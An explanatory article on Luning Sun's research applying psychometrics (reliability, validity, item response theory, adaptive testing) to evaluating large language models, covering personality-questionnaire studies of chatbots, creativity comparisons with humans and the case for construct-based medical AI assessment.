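# Luning Sun on applying psychometrics to the evaluation of AI systems

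## Luning Sun's background and how psychological tests are built and checked

Luning Sun is a research associate at the Psychometrics Centre of the University of Cambridge's Judge Business School. Psychometrics is the science of building psychological tests and checking what they measure. The people tested are usually pupils, patients or job applicants. Since 2023, Sun has co-written papers that apply psychometrics to AI systems, mainly the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers publish test scores with nearly every new model, but Sun and the co-authors argue that these scores are poor predictors of how a model will perform on tasks that were not in the test.

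### Career and part in the AI papers

Sun earned a first degree in psychology from Zhejiang University in Hangzhou in 2008, a master's in neurocognitive psychology in Munich in 2010 and a PhD in psychology at Cambridge in 2014. Sun's early research was clinical. The Psychometrics Centre's *Dr Luning Sun* lists three projects at Munich's psychiatric hospital: a validity study of computer-written interpretations of the MMPI-2 (a long personality questionnaire that clinicians use), a meta-analysis of norms for neuropsychological tests, and a brain-imaging study of patients with schizophrenia. It also lists Sun as the centre's Research Director and as project director of the International Cognitive Ability Resource, a free public bank of ability-test questions. Cambridge Judge Business School's staff profile, *Luning Sun*, instead lists Sun as a research associate in Organisational Behaviour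 whose research covers personality and ability assessment, adaptive testing in clinical assessment, and test development for schools and employers.

Most of the papers listed in Exaly's *Luning Sun publications by year* (2024) are about making or checking tests. Two concern software that generates number-series puzzles, and another shortens a screening test of visual perception. A fourth, *A New Digital Assessment of Mental Health and Well-being in the Workplace* (Sierk, Travers and colleagues, 2022), which Sun co-wrote, shows how such tests are usually built. It describes a questionnaire called the Unmind Index. Clinicians wrote the questions and screened them for face validity, meaning whether a question looks as if it asks about the right thing. The researchers then put the questions to 1,104 British adults and ran a factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of questions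 whose answers rise and fall together. They used the results to discard weak questions and sort the rest into subscales. The finished index has 26 questions, seven subscales and an overall score.

Sun's role in the AI work differs from paper to paper. Sun is a middle author on *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, a study that gave personality questionnaires to language models. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, a position paper by Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), argues for measuring an AI system's underlying abilities instead of its scores on particular tasks. Sun is a corresponding author on that paper and supervised the work jointly with Fang Luo of Beijing Normal University and Xing Xie of Microsoft Research Asia. Luo and Xie started the project, and Xiting Wang and Liming Jiang wrote the early drafts. Sun is first author of *Beyond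 Benchmarks* (Sun, Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), which extends the argument to AI in health care, and wrote its original draft. Sun is ninth of more than two dozen authors on *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues), which introduced ADeLe, a set of scales for predicting where AI systems succeed and fail.

The personality, position and medical papers all disclose that Invesco, an investment company, supported Sun financially through a philanthropic donation to the business school. Microsoft Research Asia's Collaborative Research Program helped fund the position paper, as did public bodies in China, Europe and the United States. Wang and Xie worked for Microsoft Research Asia when they wrote it and disclosed that they might own Microsoft stock. These ties are relevant because Microsoft sells AI products, although the paper's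 argument that current test scores mean less than they seem to does not obviously benefit a company that sells AI.

### What a benchmark score leaves out

The standard test in AI is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which developers score their systems, usually by the share answered correctly. Benchmarks become less useful as models improve. By early 2025 the leading models were scoring above 90% on MMLU, a popular exam-style benchmark that had once been hard, so their scores no longer showed clear differences between them. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) offered a replacement in *Humanity's Last Exam*, with 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 specialists in subjects from category theory to Biblical Hebrew. They tested every candidate question on leading models and discarded those the models could answer. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions for human review.

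In early 2025, the best score on the full set was 8%, by OpenAI's o1. Scores were low partly because the questions had been chosen because the models of the day got them wrong. Phan and colleagues did not expect scores to stay low. Models had quickly gone from near-zero to near-perfect scores on other benchmarks, and the team thought a score above 50% on the new one was plausible by the end of 2025. They also warned that high scores would show expert-level performance on closed questions with known answers, but would not alone show that a model could do research unaided.

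Even a score in the useful middle of the range is only a total, so two systems with the same score may fail on quite different questions. Sun and colleagues give a medical example. GPT-4 passed Japan's national licensing examinations for doctors, but language models taking those examinations sometimes chose options that a doctor must never choose, and the score counts these the same as any other wrong answer. Cambridge Judge Business School's *How psychometrics can enhance AI healthcare evaluation* (2025) notes that one of these options was euthanasia, which is illegal in Japan.

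The total also gives little help in predicting how a system will do on a new task. A human doctor's good examination result predicts good work on many things the examination left out, because the doctor uses the same knowledge and judgement in both. But an AI system can pass and then make mistakes that no doctor with that mark would make. Adding tasks does not solve this problem. BIG-Bench has more than 200 tasks, including some on biology and medicine, and Wang and colleagues still think it insufficient for judging a general medical assistant, whose users will bring problems nobody listed. The scores themselves can also be unreliable, because developers may have trained a model on the benchmark's own questions (data contamination), and a small rewording of the prompt can change a model's answers.

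### Constructs, reliability and validity

Psychologists have faced versions of these problems for over a century. They work around them by starting with a construct, which is an ability or trait that nobody can observe directly and that a tester infers from behaviour. For example, the construct of extraversion explains why talking to strangers, going to parties and speaking up in meetings tend to go together.

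Some constructs start from observation, such as psychological resilience, which researchers proposed to explain why certain children did well despite poverty or family discord. Others come from data. Psychologists arrived at the Big Five (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness) by running factor analyses on many words that describe personality. Either way, the definition may later be revised. Psychologists first treated self-esteem as a single overall feeling of worth, then separated a person's long-term level from their level at a given moment.

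A test of a construct must first be consistent. This consistency, across items (the individual questions), occasions or raters, is called reliability. A personality questionnaire has poor test-retest reliability if it ranks a group of people one way in March and quite another way in April. Inter-rater reliability is poor if two examiners watch the same medical student with the same patient and give very different marks. Parallel forms are two versions of a test meant to be equivalent, as when an examination board prepares a second paper for candidates who were ill. Both versions should give a candidate about the same result.

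The usual theory behind all this is classical test theory. As *Reconceptualizing Social and Emotional Competence Assessment in School Settings* sets it out, an observed score X is the sum of a true score T and a random error e. Reliability is then the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores. (Variance measures how widely scores spread around their average.) Since nobody can see T, testers estimate reliability from the answers, most often with Cronbach's alpha, which measures how far the items in a test hang together:

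α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

Here k is the number of items. If four items each have a variance of 1 and people's total scores have a variance of 10, then α = 4/3 × (1 − 4/10) = 0.80.

Alpha depends on the variance of the total score. If answers to the four items were unrelated, the variance of the total would be the sum of the four item variances, 4, and alpha would be 0. If each person gave the same answer to all four items, the total would have a variance of 16 and alpha would be 1. The variance of 10 in the example means that people who score high on one item tend to score high on the others, with an average correlation of 0.5. Alpha also rises with the number of items. Eight items with that same correlation give 0.89, though they are no more closely related than the four were, so a high alpha is less impressive on a long test. As a real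 example, *Feasibility and preliminary efficacy of app-based audio tools to improve sleep health* cites an alpha of 0.84 for a short, widely used scale of mental well-being.

A test must be valid as well as consistent. Validity is the extent to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. A tape measure gives almost the same head circumference every time, but head circumference does not measure intelligence. Testers collect several kinds of evidence for validity.

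Convergent validity is a test's agreement with other measures of the same or a closely related construct. Tian and Dai (2020), in *Developing a Computerized Adaptive Test to Assess Stress in Chinese College Students*, gave 972 students 226 questions drawn from eight existing scales. They built their new test from seven and set aside the eighth, the Perceived Stress Scale, to check whether the new test agreed with it.

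A test has discriminant validity when its scores are only weakly related to measures of things it isn't meant to test. An arithmetic test made of long word problems may lack this, because pupils who calculate well but read slowly will do badly, and the marks will correlate too strongly with reading scores.

Criterion validity is how closely test scores relate to an outcome outside the test. For example, scores on a depression questionnaire should agree with a clinician's diagnosis. When the outcome comes later, this is called predictive validity. Wang and colleagues give the example that people who score higher on intelligence tests tend to score higher on the SAT, the American college admission test. This kind of evidence would matter most to a hospital considering an AI system, because the hospital cares about patients and only indirectly about exams.

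### Item response theory and adaptive testing

Classical test theory adds up the correct answers, and most AI benchmarks do the same. Every item then counts equally, however easy or hard, and the total gives no estimate of how a test taker would do on a particular new item. An item's apparent difficulty also shifts with the group that happens to take it: a sum that looks hard in one school looks easy in another. Item response theory (IRT) deals with these limits by modelling each answer separately. In its two-parameter form, the probability P that a test taker gets an item right is

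P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ (theta) is the test taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination, or how sharply the item separates people just above its difficulty from people just below. Ability and difficulty sit on one scale, on which testers commonly set the average person at 0 and one standard deviation at 1.

An item with discrimination a = 1.5 and difficulty b = 1 is somewhat hard for the average person. A test taker at θ = 2 answers it correctly 82% of the time, and one at θ = 0 does so 18% of the time. At θ = 1, where ability equals difficulty, the chance is exactly half. If the discrimination were 0.5, the 82% and 18% would become 62% and 38%, so an answer would give the tester much less information about the test taker's ability. The depression questions that Tan, Cai and colleagues (2018) collected in *Development and Validation of an Item Bank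 for Depression Screening* had an average discrimination of 1.784, under a related model for questions with graded answers.

The tester first has to estimate a and b for each item from the answers of many people. Tan and colleagues used 1,135. The tester can then use the model to estimate a person's ability, θ, from their answers. Suppose someone gets an item of difficulty 0 right and an item of difficulty 2 wrong, both with a = 1.5. The chance of this result is 48% at θ = 0 and 67% at θ = 1, and no other value of θ makes it higher. So 1 is the best estimate, though a rough one after two answers. Because the items share a common scale, the tester can compare this estimate with the estimate for somebody who answered entirely different items. This is a large attraction for AI evaluation, since evaluators could retire questions that have leaked into training data and still compare new AI models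 with old ones.

Adaptive testing uses the model during the test to choose items whose difficulty matches the test taker's ability, because those items provide the most information about that person. In the two-parameter model, an item's information is a²P(1 − P), which is greatest when P is one half. The item above gives 0.56 units for a test taker at θ = 1 but only 0.02 for one at θ = −2, who will almost certainly fail it. The standard error of an ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information, so reducing it to 0.5 takes about 4 units. That would require eight such items for the first test taker and 164 for the second.

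A computerized adaptive test therefore starts with a guess, usually that the test taker is average, and picks the item from its bank that gives the most information at that level. After each answer, the program re-estimates θ and picks again, generally choosing a harder item after a right answer and an easier one after a wrong answer. It stops when the standard error is small enough. Asking fewer questions matters in clinical work, one of Sun's research interests before AI, because patients are tired or unwell and nurses are short of time. In *Computerized adaptive testing of population psychological distress*, Stochl, Böhnke and colleagues (2015) used 3,445 people's answers to a 30-question general health form to simulate a version that matches its questions to each person's level of distress.

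Other researchers have since proposed the technique for AI. In *Position: AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans*, Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue for fitting the test to each model instead of using a fixed set of questions. In *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Zheng and Jiang (2026) apply it to medical benchmarks, which are expensive to run in full repeatedly. The statistical model assumes that an item's difficulty, b, is the same for everybody, and this needs checking before anyone reuses difficulties estimated on people. Sometimes the assumption is wrong. For example, a question about crying can work differently for men and women who are equally depressed. Psychometricians call this differential item functioning and have statistical tests for it. Wang and colleagues suggest using those tests to compare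 humans with AI systems. An item that most people find easy may be hard for an AI system, or the other way round.

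## 2023 to 2025: giving personality and creativity tests to language models

A chatbot can fill in a personality questionnaire and get a score. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) tested whether such scores mean anything. The July 2023 preprint, on which Sun was fourth of nine authors, covered five versions of Google's PaLM. By March 2025 the team had added models from Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, making 18 in all. Nature Machine Intelligence published the study in December 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. All 18 models are now old, and the newest is a version of GPT-4o from August 2024.

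### Turning one model into 1,250 respondents

Psychometricians estimate reliability and validity from differences between respondents, and a single model is only one respondent. The team therefore had each model answer in the roles of many different people. They took 50 short biographies from a collection of dialogues and combined each with five ways of introducing a question and five ways of presenting the answer scale, which gave 1,250 simulated respondents.

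One prompt tells the model to respond as somebody who loves mushroom ravioli, has never met their father, has a mother who works at a bank, and works in an animal shelter. It then asks the model to rate how accurately the statement "I value cooperation over competition" describes the respondent, from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate).

Each simulated respondent answered 419 such questions, so each model gave 523,750 answers. Three hundred of the questions came from the IPIP-NEO, a free version of a commercial Big Five questionnaire, and 44 came from the shorter Big Five Inventory. The other 75 came from 11 scales on mood, aggression, values and creativity. The team put every question in a separate prompt so a model's earlier answers could not influence its later ones.

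The team limited the models' answers to a fixed set of options. For the PaLM models, they took the option to which the model gave the highest probability. They could not always get these probabilities for the other models, so they used software that restricted the output to one of the permitted options. The authors acknowledge that free text, which chatbots normally produce, might give a more realistic picture.

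### Which models gave meaningful scores

Instruction tuning made the biggest difference. None of the six base models among the 18 tested gave usable scores. For Llama 2 70B, Cronbach's alpha ranged from −0.63 to 0.07 across the five traits, so its answers to questions about the same trait were almost uncorrelated on average. GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B, the largest instruction-tuned PaLM, had alphas of at least 0.95 on every trait. But the IPIP-NEO has 60 questions per trait, and with that many questions, an average correlation of about 0.24 between answers is enough for an alpha of 0.95.

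A harder check is whether the two Big Five questionnaires agree on each trait (convergent validity) and distinguish between different traits (discriminant validity). The team required correlations for the same trait to exceed correlations for different traits by at least 0.40 on average.

| Model | Type | Same trait | Different traits | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | base | 0.05 | 0.29 | −0.24 |
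| Llama 2 70B | base | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | instruction-tuned | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | instruction-tuned | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | instruction-tuned | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | instruction-tuned | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | instruction-tuned | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.51 |

(The figures are average correlations between the two questionnaires. Some gaps are off by 0.01 because of rounding.)

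Five of the 12 instruction-tuned models clearly missed the 0.40 threshold. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only OpenAI model among the five. Two others, Llama 2-Chat 70B and GPT-4o mini, met the threshold in one of the preprint's tables and narrowly missed it in another.

Even for the models that passed, scores on different traits had correlations of around 0.4, whereas in people the Big Five are only weakly related. One possible reason is that the scores on every trait partly reflect how likeable the person in the biography seems overall.

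The authors also ran an exploratory factor analysis to see whether questions about the same trait grouped together as they do in human data. For Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, more than 72% of the questions grouped with the right trait. For Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, which had just met the 0.40 requirement, fewer than 45% did. The authors treat these figures with great caution because the 1,250 respondents share 50 biographies and so are not independent.

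To test criterion validity, the team looked for correlations already known from human studies, such as agreeable people being much less aggressive. The PaLM models with 62 billion parameters or more showed this pattern at good to excellent strength. For Llama 2 and Mixtral, only the instruction-tuned versions showed it, at moderate to excellent strength. Conscientiousness in Flan-PaLM 540B correlated at 0.74 with valuing achievement and at 0.73 with valuing conformity, which is also consistent with human studies.

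But these outcomes were also measured by questionnaires, which the same simulated respondents filled in. A model that has learned from its training text that kind people rarely get into fights will produce the right correlation without behaving kindly. Psychologists call this problem common method bias. The researchers recognised it, so they also tested the models on a writing task.

### Setting a personality by prompt

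Before that, they tried to set a model's personality. They used 104 adjectives that mark the high or low end of a trait, most of them adapted from a list by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg. Adding "a bit", "very" or "extremely" gave nine levels. At the fourth level of extraversion, just below the middle, the prompt describes somebody who is a bit introverted, a bit silent and a bit timid. At the ninth, the person is extremely extraverted, extremely talkative and extremely bold. The team attached these descriptions to the 50 biographies, which made 2,250 profiles, and gave the 300-question test again.

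They tested the 12 instruction-tuned models. In 11 of them, the average rank correlation between the requested level and the measured score was at least 0.80. A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o's median extraversion score rose from 1.02 at the lowest level to 4.90 at the highest, on a scale from 1 to 5. The correlation can be high even when the score changes little. For extraversion, Mistral 7B Instruct had a correlation of 0.80, but its score rose only from 2.32 to 3.10.

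Setting all five traits at once was harder. GPT-4o's scores then differed by an average of 2.52 points, out of a possible 4, between the "extremely low" and "extremely high" prompts, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's differed by 0.98.

If a prompt describes somebody as talkative and the questionnaire then has an item about being talkative, the test partly measures reading comprehension, so the writing task is better evidence. The team gave the same 2,250 profiles to the largest model in each family and asked for Facebook status updates on topics such as work, friends and romance, aiming for up to 1.125 million updates per model. They then ran the updates through Apply Magic Sauce, a program trained on real people's posts to predict personality from text.

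Across the four models, the program's ratings correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people. The ratings also followed the levels the team had asked for, with average rank correlations between 0.68 and 0.82 depending on the model. The weakest single correlation was 0.47, for openness in Flan-PaLM 540B.

The comparison with people favors the models, because the profiles range from "extremely low" to "extremely high" while most real people are near the middle, and a wider spread of scores raises the correlation. The questionnaire answers and the updates also came from the same descriptions, which the updates may sometimes have simply repeated. For example, the low-openness prompt called the person "extremely socially conservative", and the low-openness updates expressed conservative political views. The authors suggest that biases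 in the training data may explain such associations, but the prompt itself could explain this one.

The experiment shows that a personality described in the prompt appears in a chatbot's writing as well as in its questionnaire answers, which is useful for anyone building chatbots with a particular character. It does not show that questionnaire scores predict what an ordinary chatbot will do when its prompt contains no such description.

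### The authors' warnings

The authors worry that the ability to set a model's personality could be misused. People are easier to persuade when the message suits their personality, so a company or a propagandist could fit a chatbot to each user. Shaping a model's personality could also make machine-written misinformation harder to spot, since one detection method relies on the flat emotional tone of much AI text. But the authors also think developers could use the same method to steer models away from very low agreeableness or high neuroticism, and to check them for toxic behaviour before release.

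St John's College's *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits* reports that the authors want urgent regulation and have made their data and code public so that others can audit models. In the same article, Gregory Serapio-García, a joint first author, says rules are pointless if nobody knows what they are measuring. Two of the other authors, Stephen Fitz and Peter Romero, later reported with colleagues in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) that changing a model's personality also changes its capabilities and safety.

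### Whether the scores are stable and predict behaviour

Two later studies are much less encouraging about questionnaires. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, in *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, tested 25 open-source models and collected more than 2 million responses. They gave each model the 44-question Big Five Inventory and a test of "dark" traits such as narcissism, in 250 question orders. Changing the order changed the answers even with the randomness in the models' output switched off. Larger models were steadier than small ones, but even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, answers to the same question had a standard deviation above 0.3 on a five-point scale.

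Two obvious remedies did not make the answers more consistent. Letting a model reason before it answered usually made its answers more variable, including in newer models such as Claude Opus 4.1. Tosato and colleagues also rewrote questions that make little sense for a machine, changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", for example, but the answers varied about as much as before.

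Serapio-García and colleagues have a good answer to the objection about question order. They asked each question separately, so order could not affect the results. They could add that a trait score averages many questions and should vary less than any one answer. But a chatbot's replies depend on the conversation so far, and scores from isolated questions may not describe it well after twenty messages. Rewording is a bigger problem for them, because they varied the text around each question but always kept the test makers' wording of the question itself. When Tosato and colleagues paraphrased the questions in 100 ways, the largest models' answers became more variable.

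In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) compared test scores directly with behaviour. They gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, and paired each questionnaire with a realistic task. For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for men and women, and the researchers counted gender-stereotyped words. For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods in American cities to users who differed only in race. For morality, they gave advice on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague who is doing poor work.

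The questionnaires did reasonably well on the usual checks. The models' answers mostly stayed consistent when the wording changed slightly, though not when the answer options were reversed, and scores for sexism and racism were related in the way psychologists would expect. But the scores did not match how the models behaved. For sexism and racism, models that looked less prejudiced on the questionnaire tended to show more bias in the task. A plausible explanation is that developers train models to reject openly prejudiced statements like those in the questionnaires, but this does less to reduce subtler bias in a letter or a list of neighbourhoods.

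Jung and colleagues also criticise the personality study by name. By their count, it found good reliability and validity in only 8 of its 18 models, and they note that its results could depend on which biographies the team chose. Jung and colleagues treat each model as one individual and compare 17 of them, whereas the personality study compares 1,250 characters played by the same model. (Whether a prompted character counts as a person comes up again in the debate over using human tests.) The two results are therefore compatible. GPT-4o may play an agreeable character consistently, and a questionnaire may still be a poor way to find out whether GPT-4o is more agreeable than another model.

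Serapio-García and colleagues can fairly object that prejudice differs from the Big Five and that correlations across 17 models are imprecise. They can also point out that they called for this kind of check, and Serapio-García has warned that a chatbot may describe itself as very agreeable and then act aggressively in a real task. Still, the study by Jung and colleagues is more relevant to how an ordinary chatbot will behave, and its conclusion is that the questionnaires they tried should not be trusted.

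### Scoring ideas instead of self-descriptions

One way around the problem is to test what a model can produce. The personality study had checked openness against scales on which respondents rate how creative they feel. In *Large Language Models show both individual and collective creativity comparable to humans* (2024), joint first authors Sun and Yuzhuo Yuan and their colleagues collected ideas and stories and had people rate them, so a model could not do well by calling itself creative.

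The study used 13 tasks. In some, participants had to list as many ideas as possible, such as ways to keep warm on a desert island. In others, they had to solve practical problems, such as improving a bicycle, or write short pieces, such as a story that connects several emojis. In China, 467 people did one of two sets of these tasks as part of an admission exam for a master's degree. Between April and June 2023, the researchers gave the same tasks, in Chinese, to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude and two Chinese models, Qwen and SparkDesk.

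Five psychology students rated each answer without knowing who or what had written it, usually on a scale from 1 to 5. They agreed with one another fairly well. They rated the human answers and most of the model answers in separate rounds, so their strictness may have changed between rounds, though they rated one batch of GPT-3.5 answers in both.

On average, the models ranked in the 46th percentile of the human participants. Claude and GPT-4 did best, at the 52nd. The models were slightly better than the typical participant at producing ideas (55th percentile) and solving problems (59th). They were much worse at creative writing (25th), where raters found their advertising slogans generic.

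Users can ask a model the same thing many times and keep the best answer, so Sun and colleagues also measured what they call collective creativity. They mixed ten answers from one model with the answers of a randomly chosen group of people, picked out the ten best, and varied the size of the group until the people and the model each supplied half. That took 8 people for GPT-3.5 and 10 for GPT-4 and Claude.

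Each person in this comparison answered only once, so the result does not show that a model can do the work of ten people. Ten answers from a model were about as good as one answer each from eight to ten people. Beyond the first ten, matching each additional person took about two more model answers, or about seven in creative writing. In a pool of all the answers, people wrote two thirds of the best ones.

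A likely reason for the falling returns is that the models repeat themselves. In every task, the human answers varied more than the models' did. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) see this variety as something human groups have and models cannot replace.

The applicants and the models had all worked alone. Sun and colleagues note that people usually brainstorm better separately than together, but they wanted to see the comparison made with real teams. *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*, a later paper by Hu, Jiang and colleagues with Sun as last author, compared 4,541 ideas from teams of AI agents with 341 from human teams on six problem-solving tasks. The AI teams' ideas were more creative by 1.5 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average AI idea scored higher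 than about 93% of the human ones.

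## 2023 to 2026: the argument for measuring constructs instead of task scores

Psychometrics can be useful in AI evaluation even if no machine is given a test written for people. In October 2023, three months after the personality preprint, Wang and colleagues posted a position paper, *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*. It argues that evaluators should identify and measure the constructs behind an AI system's performance, instead of scoring the system on one task after another. The computer science magazine Communications of the ACM published the paper online in April 2026 and in print in its May issue.

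Their main reason is that nobody can list in advance what people will ask a general-purpose system to do. One of their examples is a mathematical proof in the style of a Shakespeare play. Xie made the same point on Microsoft Research's podcast *Abstracts* (2023), saying that traditional methods have particular trouble predicting performance in unfamiliar scenarios. The proposal rests on an assumption from behavioural science that a fairly small number of constructs can account for a wide range of behaviour.

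### Three claims for constructs

Wang and colleagues claim that measuring constructs lets evaluators predict performance on unforeseen tasks, explain failures and check the quality of their tests. Their evidence for prediction comes from people. Cognitive ability, self-esteem and hope predict students' grades, and personality predicts health, job satisfaction and criminal activity. By analogy, someone who only wants to know whether a program can drive should test its driving, but a test of spatial reasoning would be more informative if the program should also recognise rotated shapes and draw engineering blueprints.

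The paper then goes much further, claiming that if an AI system is excellent at communication, clinical reasoning and problem-solving, "we can confidently predict its performance as a general medical assistant", even in kinds of medicine that do not exist yet. This is too strong, because the human findings are correlations among people, who have similar brains and learn in similar ways. Language models can fail at things people find easy while doing well at things they find hard. For example, Zhuang and colleagues mention that models have been confused about which of 9.12 and 9.9 is larger.

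Zhuang and colleagues still expect prediction to work, because language models resemble one another. Most use the same basic design, learn by predicting the next word and train on overlapping text. They cite a study that used records of past experiments to predict scores for new combinations of model, size and task. Its predictions explained more than 95% of the variance. This is good evidence that models behave regularly on familiar kinds of task, but it doesn't show that prediction would work for a medical practice yet to be invented.

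The second claim, about explanation, has some direct evidence from AI. Wang and colleagues cite a factor analysis by Burnell and three co-authors, including José Hernández-Orallo, who also co-wrote the position paper. Burnell's team analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. According to *Beyond Benchmarks*, the factors accounted for 82% of the variance, so three scores per model capture most of the differences between them.

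But 29 models is a small sample for 27 tasks. The Unmind Index, a questionnaire of about that length, had over a thousand respondents. Models from the same developer also share data and design, so these 29 provide less information than 29 unrelated models would. Since all 27 tasks went into the analysis, the 82% does not show how well the factors predict a task that was left out.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) give a rival explanation for correlated scores in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*. They imagine a benchmark called IntelliBench, whose makers say it measures general intelligence because models that do well on other benchmarks also do well on it. But the scores may be correlated only because bigger models with more training data do better on everything. *Conclusion*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, describes research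 in which a model's ability, as estimated by item response theory, rises by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in computing power.

The journal version cites *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), a study of whether models' scores on different abilities correlate as people's do. If they do, model size could be the reason. That may not matter to an evaluator who only wants predictions, but a developer who wants to know why a model misread an X-ray report learns little from its size. The ADeLe team has since moved away from this approach. In the *ADELE technical blog*, it calls for better alternatives to factor analysis and defines the abilities it measures in advance.

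The third claim, about quality checks, is the safest because it does not require AI systems to resemble people. Any test should give stable results and predict something its users care about. But checking this requires data that developers often keep to themselves. *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, including Xie, 2026) argues that evaluators need a model's result on each question, because a total score is not enough to diagnose what is wrong with a test.

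### Why a human test can mislead

Wang and colleagues warn against simply giving existing human tests to AI systems, because the answers may be unstable. Reversing the order of the questions barely affects a person's answers but can substantially change a language model's. The link between a construct and its indicators may also not hold. Psychologists treat fast processing as a sign of intelligence in people, but small language models usually run faster than large ones without being more intelligent. Some constructs would also need new definitions. For AI, Wang and colleagues would define emotional intelligence as recognising, understanding and responding to people's emotions, leaving out awareness of one's own.

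The warning applies to the personality study that Sun co-wrote the same year. That study checked reliability and validity separately for each model, which partly addresses the worry about unstable answers for the models that passed. The checks do not settle whether extraversion is the same trait in a model as in a person, or whether the Big Five are the traits on which models differ most.

Sühr and colleagues object more fundamentally that it is an "ontological error" to treat a model's score on a human test as a measurement of the human trait. A heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm may show a number, they write, but nobody would conclude from a reading of zero that the robot was dead. Test makers choose and weight their questions using answers from a particular population, such as English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89, and a language model does not belong to it. Traits such as anxiety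 and trust may also mean nothing for a language model, because they come from having a body and living among other people.

They also point out that a model can easily get a human-looking score. Suppose it answers 4 out of 5 to both "is talkative" and "is quiet". The second item is scored in reverse, so the 4 becomes a 2 and the average is 3. In one reference sample, people's averages on the Big Five ran from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model's score looks like an ordinary person's even though its answers contradict each other. The personality study's checks would catch this, because such answers lower Cronbach's alpha, often below zero. This may have happened with Llama 2 70B.

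Like Wang and colleagues, Sühr and colleagues want tests developed for AI and validated on AI, but the two groups differ on how much human vocabulary to keep. Sühr and colleagues say that anyone who claims to measure "machine intelligence" should show that their measure correlates strongly with the things that go with intelligence in people. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, likewise asks for a nomological network, a set of predictions about how a construct relates to other constructs and to things people can observe. That is a reasonable demand on a company that advertises its model's reasoning. A hospital could accept less, as long as the scores predict how the system does with the hospital's own patients.

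### Building a test for a medical assistant

Wang and colleagues divide the work into three stages, using a general medical assistant as their example. In the first stage, evaluators identify the constructs that matter, such as communication skills and clinical reasoning. They can ask experts, perhaps by the Delphi method, in which experts give their opinions anonymously so that nobody simply follows the most senior person. They can also run a factor analysis on many assistants' results across many tasks. Wang and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, and borrowing ideas from clinical psychology where these fit. One such idea is confabulation, the production of false memories by some patients with brain disease, which resembles AI systems' tendency to produce false statements.

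Next, the evaluators write questions that measure each construct and as little else as possible. A question about communication should not also depend on spatial reasoning. The questions can be abstract, like the number-series puzzles Sun had worked on, or simulate a consultation. Abstract questions make it easier to isolate one ability, while simulations are closer to the job. The evaluators then score the answers with item response theory.

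In the last stage they check the test on AI systems. They give it to the same assistant more than once to see whether the scores agree, and they check whether a high communication score predicts an outcome outside the test. They suggest user satisfaction as that outcome. For a medical assistant this is a weak criterion on its own, since a patient may be satisfied with a confident but wrong answer. Diagnoses that later prove correct would be better evidence.

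Wang and colleagues leave open whether evaluators should prompt the assistant as an ordinary patient would or look for the wording that brings out its best performance, but they distinguish two effects of prompts. Paraphrasing a question may change scores at random, which makes the test less reliable. Telling the assistant to act as a senior consultant may raise its scores every time. The test may then be less valid because it also measures an unintended second construct.

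The position paper describes how to build such a test but does not build one, so it cannot show that measuring communication and clinical reasoning this way would predict how well an assistant does its work better than a good medical benchmark does.

### Why a licensing exam is not enough

*Beyond Benchmarks*, the 2025 paper with Sun as first author, takes the medical example further. A practice is hiring a junior doctor, and one applicant, "Dr. Alex Ivy (Dr. A.I.)", has excellent marks in the United States licensing examination. Sun and seven co-authors ask how the practice should decide whether the applicant is ready to work.

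They answer by looking at how human doctors are tested. In the United Kingdom, medical students take a multiple-choice test of applied knowledge and a clinical assessment, in which they respond to situations from medical practice. Medical benchmarks mostly resemble the multiple-choice test. An AI system that passes one has shown that it can pick correct answers from a list, but it has not had to take a history from a patient.

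Sun and the co-authors propose adding practical, observational and interactive assessments. Their example of a practical one is Google's test of AMIE, an AI agent that takes medical histories and suggests diagnoses. Google's team wrote marking criteria based partly on the British clinical assessment, and patient actors and specialists rated AMIE's conversations. To test empathy, the authors suggest having a chatbot talk to an actor who has just received tragic news. A joke that might cheer up someone in a bad mood would be a serious mistake here, and a multiple-choice exam would not reveal it.

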